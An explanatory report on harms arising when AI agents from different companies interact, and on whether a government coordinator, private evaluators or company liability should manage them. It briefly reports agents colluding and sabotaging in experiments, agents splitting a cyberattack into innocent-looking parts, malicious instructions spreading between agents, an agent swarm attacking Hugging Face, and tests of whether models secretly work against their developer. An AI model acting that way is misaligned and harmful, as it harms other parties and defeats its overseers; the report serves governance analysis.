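# Risks from interacting AI agents, and whether a neutral government coordinator could manage them

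## What goes wrong between AI agents, and what a coordinator would do

An AI agent is a software system that works towards a goal over many steps with little human direction. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers' questions and process documents. As more companies do so, their agents start to act on the output of other companies' agents. Two agents that each pass their own safety tests can still do damage together, just as two medicines can be safe alone but dangerous in combination. One proposal is a neutral government coordinator, a trusted public body that would test agents from rival companies together, collect reports of failures and lead the response when something goes wrong. The main alternatives leave that work to private evaluators, or to the companies themselves under shared technical rules.

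### Agents and the companies behind them

The agents run on large language models, the kind of program that powers ChatGPT. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study written for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) define an agent as a system that plans how to make progress on a task, acts through the software tools it has, observes the result, and repeats the loop. A chatbot that answers once and stops has no such loop. An agent booking a flight might search, find the cheap fare gone, shift the dates and search again. The language model does the planning, and ordinary software turns its output into actions and feeds the results back in. When Reid and colleagues write that agents plan, negotiate or collude, they mean a pattern of behaviour and its effects, and imply nothing about intent.

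An agent usually has a developer and a deployer, which are often different companies. The developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, trains the model. The deployer puts the agent to work, as when an insurer rents a model to read claims. The developer knows how the model behaved in its own tests but may see little of how it handles the insurer's claims. The insurer can see that work but knows little about how the model was trained. If a repair garage uses its own agent to argue with the insurer's agent about a bill, neither the developer nor the insurer can see much of what the garage's agent is doing.

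An interaction failure is a harm that arises from how two or more agents affect each other, so testing each agent alone may not reveal it. It requires a link between the agents, which Reid and colleagues define as any channel through which one agent affects another. The channel can be a message, a structured request from one program to another, or a file that both agents read and write, so agents can be linked even if they never exchange messages.

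Deliberate links between agents are less common than the talk about them suggests. Reid and colleagues interviewed people at online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups in mid-2026, and had yet to see an organisation deliberately connect agents across its business functions through explicit protocols. Most of the encounters they describe are incidental. Two employees' assistants meet in a shared calendar or codebase, or a consumer's personal agent contacts a firm's customer service. The sample was small and the market moves fast, so the findings are weak evidence about next year. Still, they mean that much of the argument about coordinators concerns a situation that is still emerging.

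### The $23 million textbook

An older and much simpler case shows how the trouble starts. In the spring of 2011 a researcher in Michael Eisen's biology laboratory at Berkeley went to Amazon for a copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook by Peter Lawrence. Sellers were offering fifteen used copies, from $35.54, and two new ones, the cheaper of them at $1,730,045.91. Eisen, in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, describes how he reloaded the page day after day until he could work out what the two sellers' pricing programs were doing. (Gregory (2011), in *The Genetics of Book Price Design*, a rare-book dealer's comment on the affair, dates Eisen's post to April 22.)

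The sellers went by the names profnath and bordeebook. Once a day, profnath's program set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later bordeebook's program set its own price at 1.270589 times profnath's. A full round therefore multiplied both prices by

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

and after *n* rounds a starting price *p* had become *p* × 1.268ⁿ. When the laboratory first looked, bordeebook's copy stood at about $2.2 million. One round took it to $2.8 million and the next to $3.5 million. Ten rounds took it to $23,698,655.93, plus $3.99 shipping, which was the peak on April 18. The next day profnath's price fell to $106.23, presumably because a human being had looked at it, and bordeebook's program obediently followed to $134.97. From there, at one round a day, the same two rules would have needed about seven weeks to climb back.

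Both rules made commercial sense. Eisen supposes that profnath had the book and wanted to be the cheapest seller by a small margin. Bordeebook's rule puzzled him more, since a seller who always charges more should sell nothing. His best guess is that bordeebook did not own a copy, relied on its excellent customer ratings to attract an order, and priced the book high enough to cover buying it elsewhere if an order came.

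Each rule was also harmless by itself. Against a rival whose price stays at $100, profnath's program would move to $99.83 and bordeebook's to $127.06, and each would stay there. A tester who checked either program this way would have passed it. The problem was that the product of the two multipliers exceeded 1, which neither seller could work out from its own program alone.

As Eisen remarks, neither program had a sanity check on the prices it produced, and a ceiling of a few hundred dollars in either one would have stopped the spiral. So one party can sometimes fix an interaction failure even when it can't diagnose the failure alone, which is a reason to leave responsibility with companies.

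### Three ways to fail, and seven reasons

Agents that run on language models can go wrong in many more ways than pricing rules with one multiplier each. The most widely used classification, from Hammond, Chan and colleagues' *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), sorts failures by whether the agents share a goal and whether anybody wants them to cooperate.

Miscoordination happens when agents share a goal but fail to act together. Hammond and colleagues produced it with two driving models. They trained one copy of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on the American convention of pulling right for an emergency vehicle and another on an Indian convention of pulling left, while a separate model described the road scene to both. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations (77.5%), compared with 2 of 40 (5%) for two copies without the special training. Every driver in the failed runs followed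 its own rules of the road, so correct behavior by each agent did not guarantee joint success. The experimenters built in the clash on purpose, so the failure rate doesn't indicate how often real systems will clash. Hammond and colleagues expect this kind of failure to fade as agents get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another.

They do not expect the same of conflict, in which agents with different goals reach a worse outcome than they had to. The term covers wars and lawsuits, but also any outcome that could have been better for one agent without being worse for the others. Their example is GovSim, a set of simulations in which Piatti and colleagues had 15 language models manage a shared resource: fish in a lake, grass on a common pasture, or an environment's capacity to absorb pollution. Even the most advanced models sustained the resource in only 54% of cases. In earlier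 work on similar dilemmas, when one agent began to take too much, others often responded by taking more themselves. Making each agent more faithful to its own user would not help here, because the users' interests differ.

Collusion is cooperation that nobody outside the group wants. From 2017, German petrol stations adopted pricing programs that adapt to competitors' prices, the weather and past sales. Assad and colleagues, whose study Hammond and colleagues summarise, found that adoption raised margins over the wholesale price by 9% in markets with competition, and by 28% where just two stations competed. A program that learns from its own results can arrive at high prices without being told to collude, because high prices earn more. The evidence is indirect, since the researchers measured margins and not an agreement, and the programs were not language-model agents. Still, it comes from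 real petrol stations and customers, unlike most evidence in this literature.

The two booksellers fit none of the three types comfortably. Prices rose, but neither seller gained, and at $23 million neither was going to. Hammond and colleagues file the case under feedback loops, which belong to a separate list of seven risk factors. These are conditions that make any of the three failures more likely:

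- Information asymmetries: one agent holds knowledge that another lacks, so bargains fall through and deception can pay.
- Network effects: a small change in one agent or one connection alters how the whole group behaves.
- Selection pressures: training, and later the choices of customers, favour agents that win, including those that win by aggression or deceit.
- Destabilising dynamics: agents that keep adjusting to each other fall into runaway loops, as the pricing programs did.
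- Commitment and trust: agents that cannot make believable promises miss deals that would help both sides, and agents that can make them can also make believable threats.
- Emergent agency: a group acquires an ability or a goal that none of its members has.
- Multi-agent security: an attacker combines several agents, or plants an instruction that passes from one agent to the next.

The evidence is stronger for some of the seven problems than for others. Runaway loops have a real example in the "flash crash" of May 2010, when the American stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes while trading programs reacted to one another. Hammond and colleagues call their discussion of emergent agency speculative and say they know of no example among advanced AI agents.

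*The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of AI risks, also uses the same three failures and seven factors, and describes networks of agents that may be "individually safe but collectively dangerous". *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) claims that tests of single agents cannot predict collusion, cascading failures or leaks of information between agents. Taken literally, that is too strong, because anyone who knew both booksellers' multipliers could have predicted the spiral without running the two programs together. But nobody can reduce a language model's behaviour to one multiplier, so the claim is at least plausible for such systems. This report later considers how far the experiments support it.

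### Who governs the agents

The options for handling an interaction failure depend on who has authority over the agents involved. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings by the least governance that any two interacting agents share.

Under singular governance, one organisation runs every agent. An insurer with a chain of agents that read, check and settle claims can inspect them all, change their permissions and shut them down. Under federated governance, several organisations bring their agents into a shared environment and accept common rules, such as those of a marketplace, but each controls only its own agents. In open environments, agents meet on the public internet, where the only shared rules are the standards their owners choose to adopt, and it is sensible to distrust a stranger's agent. A company can move from one setting to another by changing where it deploys its agents,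 without new technology.

The booksellers were in the middle setting. Neither could change the other's program, but both sold through Amazon, which owned the marketplace and could have capped both their prices. Without a marketplace owner, each would have had to rely on the other's good sense.

Organisations already know some of what they need here from managing people: narrow permissions, separate duties, and records of who did what. Reid and colleagues point to places where the comparison fails. Agents act faster than a supervisor can intervene. A company can run thousands of copies of one design, so a single flaw is repeated identically in all of them, unlike in a workforce of separate people. The threat of dismissal also has no effect on an agent. Under singular governance, these problems are hard, but it is clear who is responsible for them. The case for a coordinator therefore has to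 rest on the federated and open settings, where part of the problem may be nobody's responsibility.

### Four jobs under one name

"Coordinator" covers at least four jobs, and one body need not do them all.

A coordinator could arrange joint tests, in which agents from two or more developers are observed interacting in a controlled environment. Boulanin, Blanchard and Lopes da Silva argue for this in an essay for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. They write that no current framework requires or even enables AI laboratories to examine how their agents affect each other, and they propose secure, neutral "sandboxes" where models from different providers could interact. Hammond and colleagues also see a need for joint testing, but they note that the commercial sensitivity of what developers would have to show one another is an obstacle. They suggest that governments could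 help arrange the tests.

A coordinator would also pool information about incidents. From his own records, each bookseller would have seen only a competitor who, for some reason, kept raising his price. Eisen could discover the loop by comparing both sellers' prices only because Amazon displays them to everyone. Most AI agents' records are private. Hammond and colleagues expect companies to build the shared infrastructure that earns them money, such as protocols that let agents communicate, but to underinvest in tools for reporting incidents. They see a possible case for government support for those tools.

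Setting common rules is the broadest of a coordinator's jobs. The rules might be technical, such as a standard for agent identifiers, which are verifiable labels that tie an agent to whoever is responsible for it. They might also govern conduct. The SIPRI essay calls for a "social contract" of norms on how agents may treat each other. A rule could also be a simple limit on how far a price may move in a day.

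The last job, directing a response while a failure is under way, requires the most authority. The model is the stock market's automatic circuit breakers, which suspend trading without traders' permission when prices move too violently. Hammond and colleagues raise the idea of enforced pauses for AI agents in safety-critical areas, and elsewhere they want companies and AI safety institutes to "coordinate incident response". Coordinating is much weaker than directing, because a body that can only coordinate can put the right engineers on the same call but can't order a company to switch its agents off. The difference became a practical concern in July 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

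The SIPRI essay suggests three possible coordinators for joint testing: the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency; the international network of government AI safety institutes; and the Frontier Model Forum, which the leading developers run themselves. Hammond and colleagues give governments a supporting role in some places and a regulating one in others. The proposal for a single neutral coordinator combines these ideas, though none of the work discussed here calls for one government office that does everything.

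### What "neutral" has to mean

SIPRI uses "neutral" to describe the testing environment. A neutral coordinator would also need to have no stake in which developer gains, and to make findings that neither companies nor politicians can alter. Independence from only one of these groups is not enough. An evaluator funded by the developers it examines may be free from ministers' influence but still open to pressure from those developers. A government office may take no money from any company but still answer to a politician who wants a national champion to pass or a critic's product to fail. The most likely public candidates, CAISI in the US Commerce Department (CAISSI since autumn 2026) and UK AISI in Britain, need to be independent of both companies and politicians.

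There are three competing views on who should do the four jobs. Those who favour a government coordinator would give them to a neutral public body, because they argue that no company can see or govern a whole system that includes its rivals' agents. Those who favour private evaluators would give them to independent testing firms and an industry standards body, and would limit governments' access to the findings. Those who favour company responsibility would hold whoever develops or deploys an agent responsible for the harm it causes among other agents, and would rely on shared technical rules rather than a central body to make that responsibility enforceable.

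## The case for a neutral government coordinator

Several organisations have argued for parts of a public coordinator's role. Put together, their arguments rest on five premises:

1. Agents from different companies can cause harm together.
2. No company sees both sides of an interaction between its agent and another company's.
3. Rival developers will not hand each other their unreleased models.
4. A joint test benefits every company, whoever pays for it, so each company spends too little on testing.
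5. A public body can keep companies' secrets, can use classified knowledge and owes nothing to any one competitor.

The conclusion is that a public body should test agents together, and perhaps also collect incident reports and lead the response to failures. Premises 1 to 4 are reasons to expect companies to do too little by themselves. Only premise 5 is a reason to choose a public body over, say, a private laboratory that all the companies trust.

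The claims about harm, visibility and sharing are empirical, so evidence could overturn any of them. The claim about spending is mostly arithmetic, but whether real companies face the costs and benefits it assumes is an empirical question. The claim about public bodies is partly empirical, because it depends on whether a government office can keep a secret. It also depends on whether the office owes anything to a competitor, which is determined by how legislators set it up, who funds it and who can dismiss its director.

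### What companies can see, and what they will share

Some of the most direct evidence that agents harm each other comes from a single developer's agents. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports coordination failures, collusion and sabotage in experiments on swarms of the company's own Claude agents. These results make harm between different companies' agents likely but don't demonstrate it. Agents from different companies have less in common, so a mixed group might fail more often or collude less.

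Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz (2025), in *A Wake-Up Call for Governance of Multi-Agent AI Interactions*, call it a "false assurance" to infer that agents will be safe in a group because each was safe alone. They both work for the Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research on cooperation among AI systems. In their example, supposedly safe agents could carry out cyberattacks by passing one another innocent-looking parts of the job. The premise needs only that such harm can happen, and that is already hard to deny after the booksellers' spiral. Whether a coordinator would be worth its budget depends partly on how often such harm happens.

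*Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* (Hayum, Egan and Withers, 2026) gives the most useful detail on visibility. Three researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, sent it to CAISI as comments. Google's Agent2Agent protocol, a standard for contact between agents, protects the channel between them so that outsiders can't read or alter the messages. It verifies nothing about the agent at the other end, including which company built it, which model it runs on and what software surrounds that model. Companies may not even keep a record of their own side of the exchange, because many business customers want "zero data retention", meaning the developer promises not to store the model's inputs or outputs.

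However, a cloud provider that hosts both agents can observe their traffic and computing use, and Hayum and colleagues want such providers to help detect incidents. A marketplace owner may see even more, as Amazon did with the two booksellers. The claim that no company sees both sides is therefore too strong, though it holds better for developers and deployers whose agents meet on the open internet.

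*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) cites a pilot exercise in which OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models. Rivals will therefore sometimes share models for safety tests, at least in pairs. The exercise doesn't rule out the narrower claim that they will rarely do so before release, when access is most useful to a competitor.

### Why nobody pays for the test

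Suppose six companies have agents that deal with one another. Suppose also that a joint test would cost $10 million and prevent a failure that would otherwise cost each company $3 million. No company would pay for the test alone, because it would spend $10 million to save $3 million. If all six reason this way, the test isn't run and they lose a total of $18 million, which is more than the test would have cost.

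Sharing the bill helps, but it doesn't remove the problem. If *k* companies split the cost equally, each pays 10/*k*, which is worthwhile only if it comes to less than 3. That takes at least four companies:

| Companies that pay | Cost to each payer | Net gain to each payer |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| 5 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 3.33 | −0.33 |

A company that pays nothing still saves its 3, because the failure doesn't happen. If five companies are ready to pay, the sixth can therefore stay out and expect the test to go ahead. A second company can do the same, but if a third stays out, the remaining three would lose money by paying. The test won't happen if three companies each gamble on being one of the two that can stay out.

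The example assumes the test will work. If it prevents the failure with probability *p*, the six companies save 18*p* on average, and the test is worth its cost only when *p* is above 10/18, or about 56%. None of the coordinator proposals discussed here includes an estimate of *p*.

The example also leaves out losses to anyone outside the six companies. Suppose the test costs 20 and the failure would cost customers and bystanders another 30. The companies would save only 18, so they would not pay for the test even if they acted together, although it would prevent losses of 48. This is a better argument for public funding than the original example, because the companies could in principle solve the original problem among themselves.

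### Other ways to solve the same game

The companies could set up a shared fund, with each promising to pay 1.67 if the other five did the same. A company that refused would then lose its own gain of 1.33. But the other five would still profit from going ahead without it, and that company would know this. The promise therefore works only if the companies can bind themselves to cancel when any of them refuses.

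Shared funds for AI safety already exist. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* notes that the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund supports independent research. A copy of an announcement on checksite.ru describes a $10 million fund for research on large groups of interacting agents. Its funders are the Cooperative AI Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and ARIA, a British government research agency. But rivals can agree on research grants more easily than on a test that could delay one of their products, and they also have to consider competition law when they plan tests together.

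A law could require each company to pay its share, or to show that its agent had passed a joint test before the agent dealt with other companies' agents. Where agents meet in a marketplace, the owner could put the same requirement in its membership terms, without legislation. The open internet has no owner, so a rule that binds everyone there probably has to come from the state, though the state could leave the testing to a private laboratory.

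An insurer could also solve the problem by paying for the test itself. If it covers all six companies against the failure, it stands to pay out 18, so paying for the test leaves it 8 better off. With four of the companies as clients it would still gain 2, but with three it would save only 9, less than the test costs. The insurer therefore needs a large share of the market. It also has no reason to count bystanders' losses unless the law makes its clients pay for them.

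Underinvestment by companies is an argument for pooling money or for compulsion, neither of which requires a government laboratory. A government could also pay for the test out of taxes and hire a private firm to run it. But all these arrangements need a tester that six rivals will trust with their agents, and a public body is supposed to be better placed to earn that trust.

### What a government can offer

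In 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI evaluate their models before release. Developers frequently give the centre versions with some or all of the safeguards removed, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*, and the agreements allow tests in classified settings. Sharing these versions is evidence that developers will trust a public body with models they would be unlikely to give a competitor.

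Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, wrote that companies could not carry out "evaluations tied to national security and public safety" on their own and needed to work closely with governments, Cybersecurity Dive reported. For example, to test whether a model reveals how to design a nuclear weapon, the tester has to know something about the design, and governments keep that knowledge secret.

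Her point applies to only some of the failures that can arise between agents, though. Classified knowledge is a reason for governments to test agents that could together attack a power grid or help to make a weapon. But no one needs a security clearance to check for collusion in an ordinary market, such as two pricing agents driving up the price of a hotel room. A competition authority or a university economics department might have the relevant expertise.

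OpenAI's *Building A Stronger AI Safety Authority* calls for CAISI to be the federal government's "primary authority for frontier AI safety", with permanent legal authorisation, permanent funding and more flexible hiring. It says the centre needs these resources before it can take on significant new responsibilities. At least one leading developer therefore says it would accept a public examiner, which matters when testing is voluntary. OpenAI has its own interest in this proposal, since a company that expects regulation may well prefer one federal office to a different regulator in every state.

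The claim that a public body owes nothing to any competitor is weaker than the claim that it can keep secrets. White House officials have been competing for influence over AI policy, and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* argues that writing CAISI into law would at least help insulate it. Secrecy also makes neutrality harder to check. Devin Lynch, a former White House cyber official, said in response to the new agreements that CAISI would have to "define, and publish, what it's testing for, not just who it's testing with". If a company fails a classified test while its rival passes, neither the company nor the public can easily tell whether the centre treated the two companies alike.

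### CAISI+

The most detailed plan for a stronger public body is the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a memo by a fellow in one of its policy programmes, apparently from around mid-2025. The author proposes expanding CAISI into "CAISI+", which would stay in the Commerce Department. CAISI+ would test advanced models for dangerous abilities and for behaviour such as deception, assess AI emergencies for the President, and do or fund research on making AI reliable and secure.

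The emergency role is the most ambitious part. The law would make the director the principal adviser to the President and the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise on security and foreign policy, on AI risks. The director could add threat assessments to the President's daily intelligence briefing, call emergency sessions of the Council's top committees and issue "Critical AI Threat Warnings" through the channels used for terrorism warnings.

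The Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, describes the kind of confusion such an office might prevent. After Anthropic released its Mythos model, which was unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities, the White House hastily set up a task force. Weeks later, according to the institute, the agency responsible for defending critical infrastructure from cyberattacks still had no access to the model. A director with a direct line to the President might have fixed this lack of coordination within the government.

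But the director's emergency powers would apply only to other officials, so the director could not give orders to a company. The memo suggests that CAISI+ build on the centre's voluntary agreements with companies to work out procedures for crises, including emergency access to models. It also recommends that the White House study whether the centre needs new legal powers, such as an incident reporting system backed by subpoenas, modelled on the board that investigates American plane crashes. Measured against the coordinator's four jobs, CAISI+ would do a good deal of testing, might pool information about incidents, and would advise on the response without directing it.

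CAISI+ would cost an estimated $155–275 million to set up and $67–155 million a year to run, with 80 to 150 technical staff, according to the memo. CAISI's annual budget was $10 million at the time, so the running costs would be roughly 7 to 15 times as high. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which members of Congress ask for more money for the centre's parent agency, gives the same $10 million figure. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to give CAISI a basis in law, thinks it probably needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. That is well within the memo's range, so the estimate is plausible, although Congress would still have to approve the money.

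Part of the money would go on a secure computing facility. The author wants a core site with no connection to outside networks, able to resist hackers working for a foreign state. It would be small, since tests might need only 128 to 512 advanced chips, compared with the 16,000 that Meta used to train one of its Llama models. The author warns that until the government builds such a site, the centre could not host the internal workings of companies' models without an unacceptable risk of theft.

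That facility might matter less for joint tests than for the tests the author has in mind. Two agents can interact in a test while each runs on its own developer's computers, so the government wouldn't always need to hold the models. The memo doesn't discuss tests between agents from rival developers. It focuses on what a single powerful model could do, or what somebody could do with one.

A government body can also sit outside the civil service. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a federally funded research centre, which works for a government department under a long-term arrangement but is run by an outside institution. The best-known example is NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, managed by the California Institute of Technology. The proposed laboratory could offer staff better terms than the civil service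 and would be "independent of commercial interests". It would also support the export of American AI products, so while it might treat OpenAI and Google fairly, a Chinese or French developer would have reason to doubt its neutrality.

### Proposals about agents that meet

Writers who focus on interactions tend to be much vaguer about who should be in charge. The main recent example is a memo from a workshop that the Cooperative AI Foundation and the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, held at a 2026 conference in Paris. The workshop brought together 40 experts from governance, policy, ethics, law and technical research. The foundation's *New Memo*, a September 2026 summary, lists five areas for action.

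Under "Identify", the memo proposes standard agent identifiers, registers of models and other ways to trace an action to whoever is accountable for it. Under "Evaluate", it calls for tests and sandboxes that show how agents behave with other systems, including whether they come into conflict, collude or give in to hostile influence. "Monitor" covers continuous observation and automatic containment that works as fast as the agents do. "Report" covers ways to identify and report incidents before they grow into wider failures. "Incentivise" covers liability, insurance and government purchasing standards that reward responsible behaviour.

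The first four areas correspond closely to a coordinator's jobs: common rules, joint tests, a response to failures and pooled information. The fifth fits better with the view that companies should answer for their own agents. The summary assigns none of the five to a central body and stresses collaboration among developers, deployers, evaluators, policymakers and regulators. The Cooperative AI Foundation's announcement of a follow-up seminar, *When AI Agents Meet* (2026), still lists as a topic which of these actors are best placed to carry out each action. The memo therefore supports the claim that somebody should do these jobs, but a reader who prefers private evaluators could accept all five areas.

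The Foundation's staff have come closer to proposing a public coordinator elsewhere. Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz compare agents to ships, which broadcast their position, speed and ownership so that others can avoid them. They propose registers of AI models, unique identifiers and centralised incident reporting as the basis for "inclusive, public oversight". They also raise the possibility of decentralised infrastructure through which agents would communicate and settle conflicts, and they look to Europe to lead. Public oversight and decentralised infrastructure may be compatible, as in shipping, where captains steer their own vessels under common rules. But ships are large, slow and hard to copy, and Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz accept that the sea is the simpler case.

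Identifiers may need the least government involvement. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a scheme in which an outside registry links each agent to a legally responsible person. They say it would require no new legislation or new government body.

Hayum and colleagues want CAISI to study how agents interact at speed and scale, look for collusion, and stress-test networks of agents under sudden changes to see how one failure leads to others. They also want research on how a malicious instruction spreads from agent to agent. CAISI would help others develop open standards for identifiers rather than impose its own.

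Their comments also contain the beginnings of an incident system. CAISI would help produce a common vocabulary for abnormal agent behaviour, so that a cloud provider and a developer could tell when they were describing the same event. It would also explore voluntary guidelines for companies to keep some records of agents' activity for a minimum period, perhaps 30 days, with restrictions on who could see them. That would directly address the problem of missing records, though companies would have a reason not to follow the guidelines, since some customers pay for zero retention. Hayum and colleagues treat CAISI as a researcher and convener, and don't ask for it to have the power to direct companies during an emergency.

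### Who would test rivals' agents together

None of these proposals explicitly calls for a government office to test how rival developers' agents interact. Hayum and colleagues want a government centre to test networks of agents and note that such networks can span several operators, but they don't say whose agents the centre should use. The SIPRI essay specifies models from different providers but leaves open who would host them. CAISI+ would have a public host and secure computers, but its author focuses on individual models.

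Governments already run joint tests. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) counts three published exercises by the international network of AI safety institutes. The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a pilot in November 2024. An exercise on languages and cybersecurity followed in February 2025, and one on AI agents, without the United States, in July 2025. The tests were joint in that the institutes divided the work of designing them and running the models. The exercises are evidence that public bodies from several countries can work on the same test. Putting one company's agent into a negotiation with its rival's would require a different kind of consent, because the companies' reported agreements with CAISI concern evaluations of their own models.

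## The case for private evaluators and an industry standards body

Rival developers might agree more readily to a joint test if a private organisation ran it rather than a government. Several AI executives and legal scholars want private organisations to do most of the testing, though most of them would still give government some power over the testers or over companies that fail.

### Why the testers might be better outside government

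The best argument is that industry can fund the staff and computing power that testing needs. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* for a testing body with substantial funding, mostly from industry, so that it could hire leading experts and afford the computing power for large tests. Private money on that scale exists. Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. That is about $200 million a year each, or 20 times CAISI's former annual budget of $10 million, though only part of it will pay for evaluation.

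Private testers might also adapt faster. Hassabis suggests updating the tests about every three months at first and dropping those that models have outgrown. A legislature could not rewrite a law that often, but a government laboratory free to set its own tests could revise them just as quickly.

Government rules can also change with elections. The American competition authorities had guidelines from April 2000 on how competitors may cooperate, but the outgoing Biden administration withdrew them in December 2024, and its successor began replacing them. A private body's rules could have survived both decisions. But a private body under federal supervision is only partly insulated from politics. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* reports critics' fear that Hassabis's plan would leave Washington with the power to shut models down. According to TechCentral, the shutdown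 of Anthropic's Fable 5 about a month before he published the plan had shown that the government could turn off a leading model overnight.

The argument that private evaluators can work across borders, because they can sign contracts with companies in any country without waiting for a treaty, is weaker. Hassabis wants his framework to cover models from everywhere, but as TechCentral points out, he doesn't explain how a body based in the United States would get Chinese developers to submit theirs. The threat of exclusion from the American market would put less pressure on a company that gives its model away online than on one that sells there.

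### Evaluators inside the companies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading developer give a team of outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. He compares the arrangement to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety promises, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. Anthropic committed to this in September 2026. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called it "a great idea" and promised that "we will do the same", according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*.

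Anthropic's first full arrangement is with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and investigated the Hugging Face attack with Redwood Research. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access as the company's own risk teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can insist on narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing what was removed. The METR employees cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models.

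OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on November 16. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a commentary that quotes the terms at length, describes the following division of work:

| Evaluator | What it examines at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against the company, and whether its safeguards would notice |
| METR | Misbehaviour during the company's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) |
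| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests of its models' behaviour |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to help monitor and correct training |

None of the four assignments covers how OpenAI's agents affect another company's agents. But METR now works inside two rival developers, so in principle it could compare both sides of a failure that neither company understands alone, as Eisen did with the booksellers.

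In practice, METR would probably lack the records. If an insurer's agent runs on an Anthropic model and a garage's agent runs on an OpenAI model, the record of their argument over a repair bill is customer data, which METR may not see at Anthropic. METR also presumably can't tell one developer what it learned in confidence from the other. Embedded evaluators are much better placed to study a failure among agents that one company runs itself. METR asked OpenAI to let it analyse internal incidents of this kind, citing the Hugging Face attack as an example, but the agreement covers only the training run.

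### A standards body for the leading developers

Hassabis models his proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. Brokers fund it, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. The AI version's board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. TechCentral describes a board with an independent majority, a stronger guarantee than Hassabis gives in his essay.

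The body would set benchmark scores above which a model counts as "frontier". Developers would share such models with it for up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first. Once the tests had proved effective, passing them could become a condition of deployment in the United States. The body would work with federal agencies and the national laboratories on tests related to national security. Hassabis adds that it could coordinate a slowdown in development among the leading companies if the danger became serious enough. If passing the tests became mandatory, this private body could block a model's deployment in the United States, a power that even the proposed CAISI+ lacks.

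Hassabis lists tests for cyberattacks, biological threats, deception and attempts to get round safeguards, but none for how rival developers' agents interact. His proposed body would still be well placed to run such tests, because it would evaluate models from all the leading developers and could test each new one against those already on the market. The exemption for every model below the frontier is a bigger gap. The booksellers' price spiral required only multiplication, and a cheap agent from a start-up can also contribute to an interaction failure.

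Hassabis leaves out a part of the financial model that is useful here, the consolidated audit trail. After the flash crash of 2010, the Securities and Exchange Commission required FINRA and the stock exchanges to build this database, which tracks buy and sell orders across the American markets. A FINRA subsidiary now runs it. An industry body can therefore see both sides of a trade between rival firms, although the government had to make the firms hand over their records.

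Hassabis told Axios that he wanted the new body at work before the end of 2026 (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). Three days after his essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a proposal based on FINRA, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed the idea. Amodei instead wanted a federal agency like the one that certifies aircraft, with power from its first day to block a release (Axios, *AI godfathers converge on regulations*, 2026). He only partly supports private evaluators, since he wants private experts to do the inspecting but the state to make the final decision.

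### Licensed verifiers and shared benchmarks

Gillian Hadfield has proposed "regulatory markets", in which the government would set outcomes, such as a limit on some kind of harm, and license private regulators to pursue them. Each developer would have to buy oversight from a licensed regulator of its choice. The regulators would compete to find cheaper or better ways to reach the outcomes, and the government would hold them accountable for the results. According to LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, which criticises the idea, supporters say that private verifiers know the technology better than officials do and that competition keeps their standards current.

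Legislators have taken up private evaluation in several forms. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would make the largest developers hire licensed verifiers to audit their handling of risk and report to federal overseers, according to LawAI. Connecticut has enacted a pilot in which the state may approve up to five verifiers, whose certificates would help a company in court without fully protecting it. California's SB 813 went further, offering developers that met an accredited private body's standards a shield against lawsuits for harm. LawAI reports that the bill failed in the 2026 session, but Gizmodo reported in September that it had been signed.

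Other state measures are more modest. California's AB 1405 would create a state register of AI auditors. The Decoder groups Illinois' SB 315 with the transparency bills of California and New York. Anthropic backed all three, but Amodei has since argued that transparency is no longer enough and that the most powerful models should have to be tested by qualified third parties.

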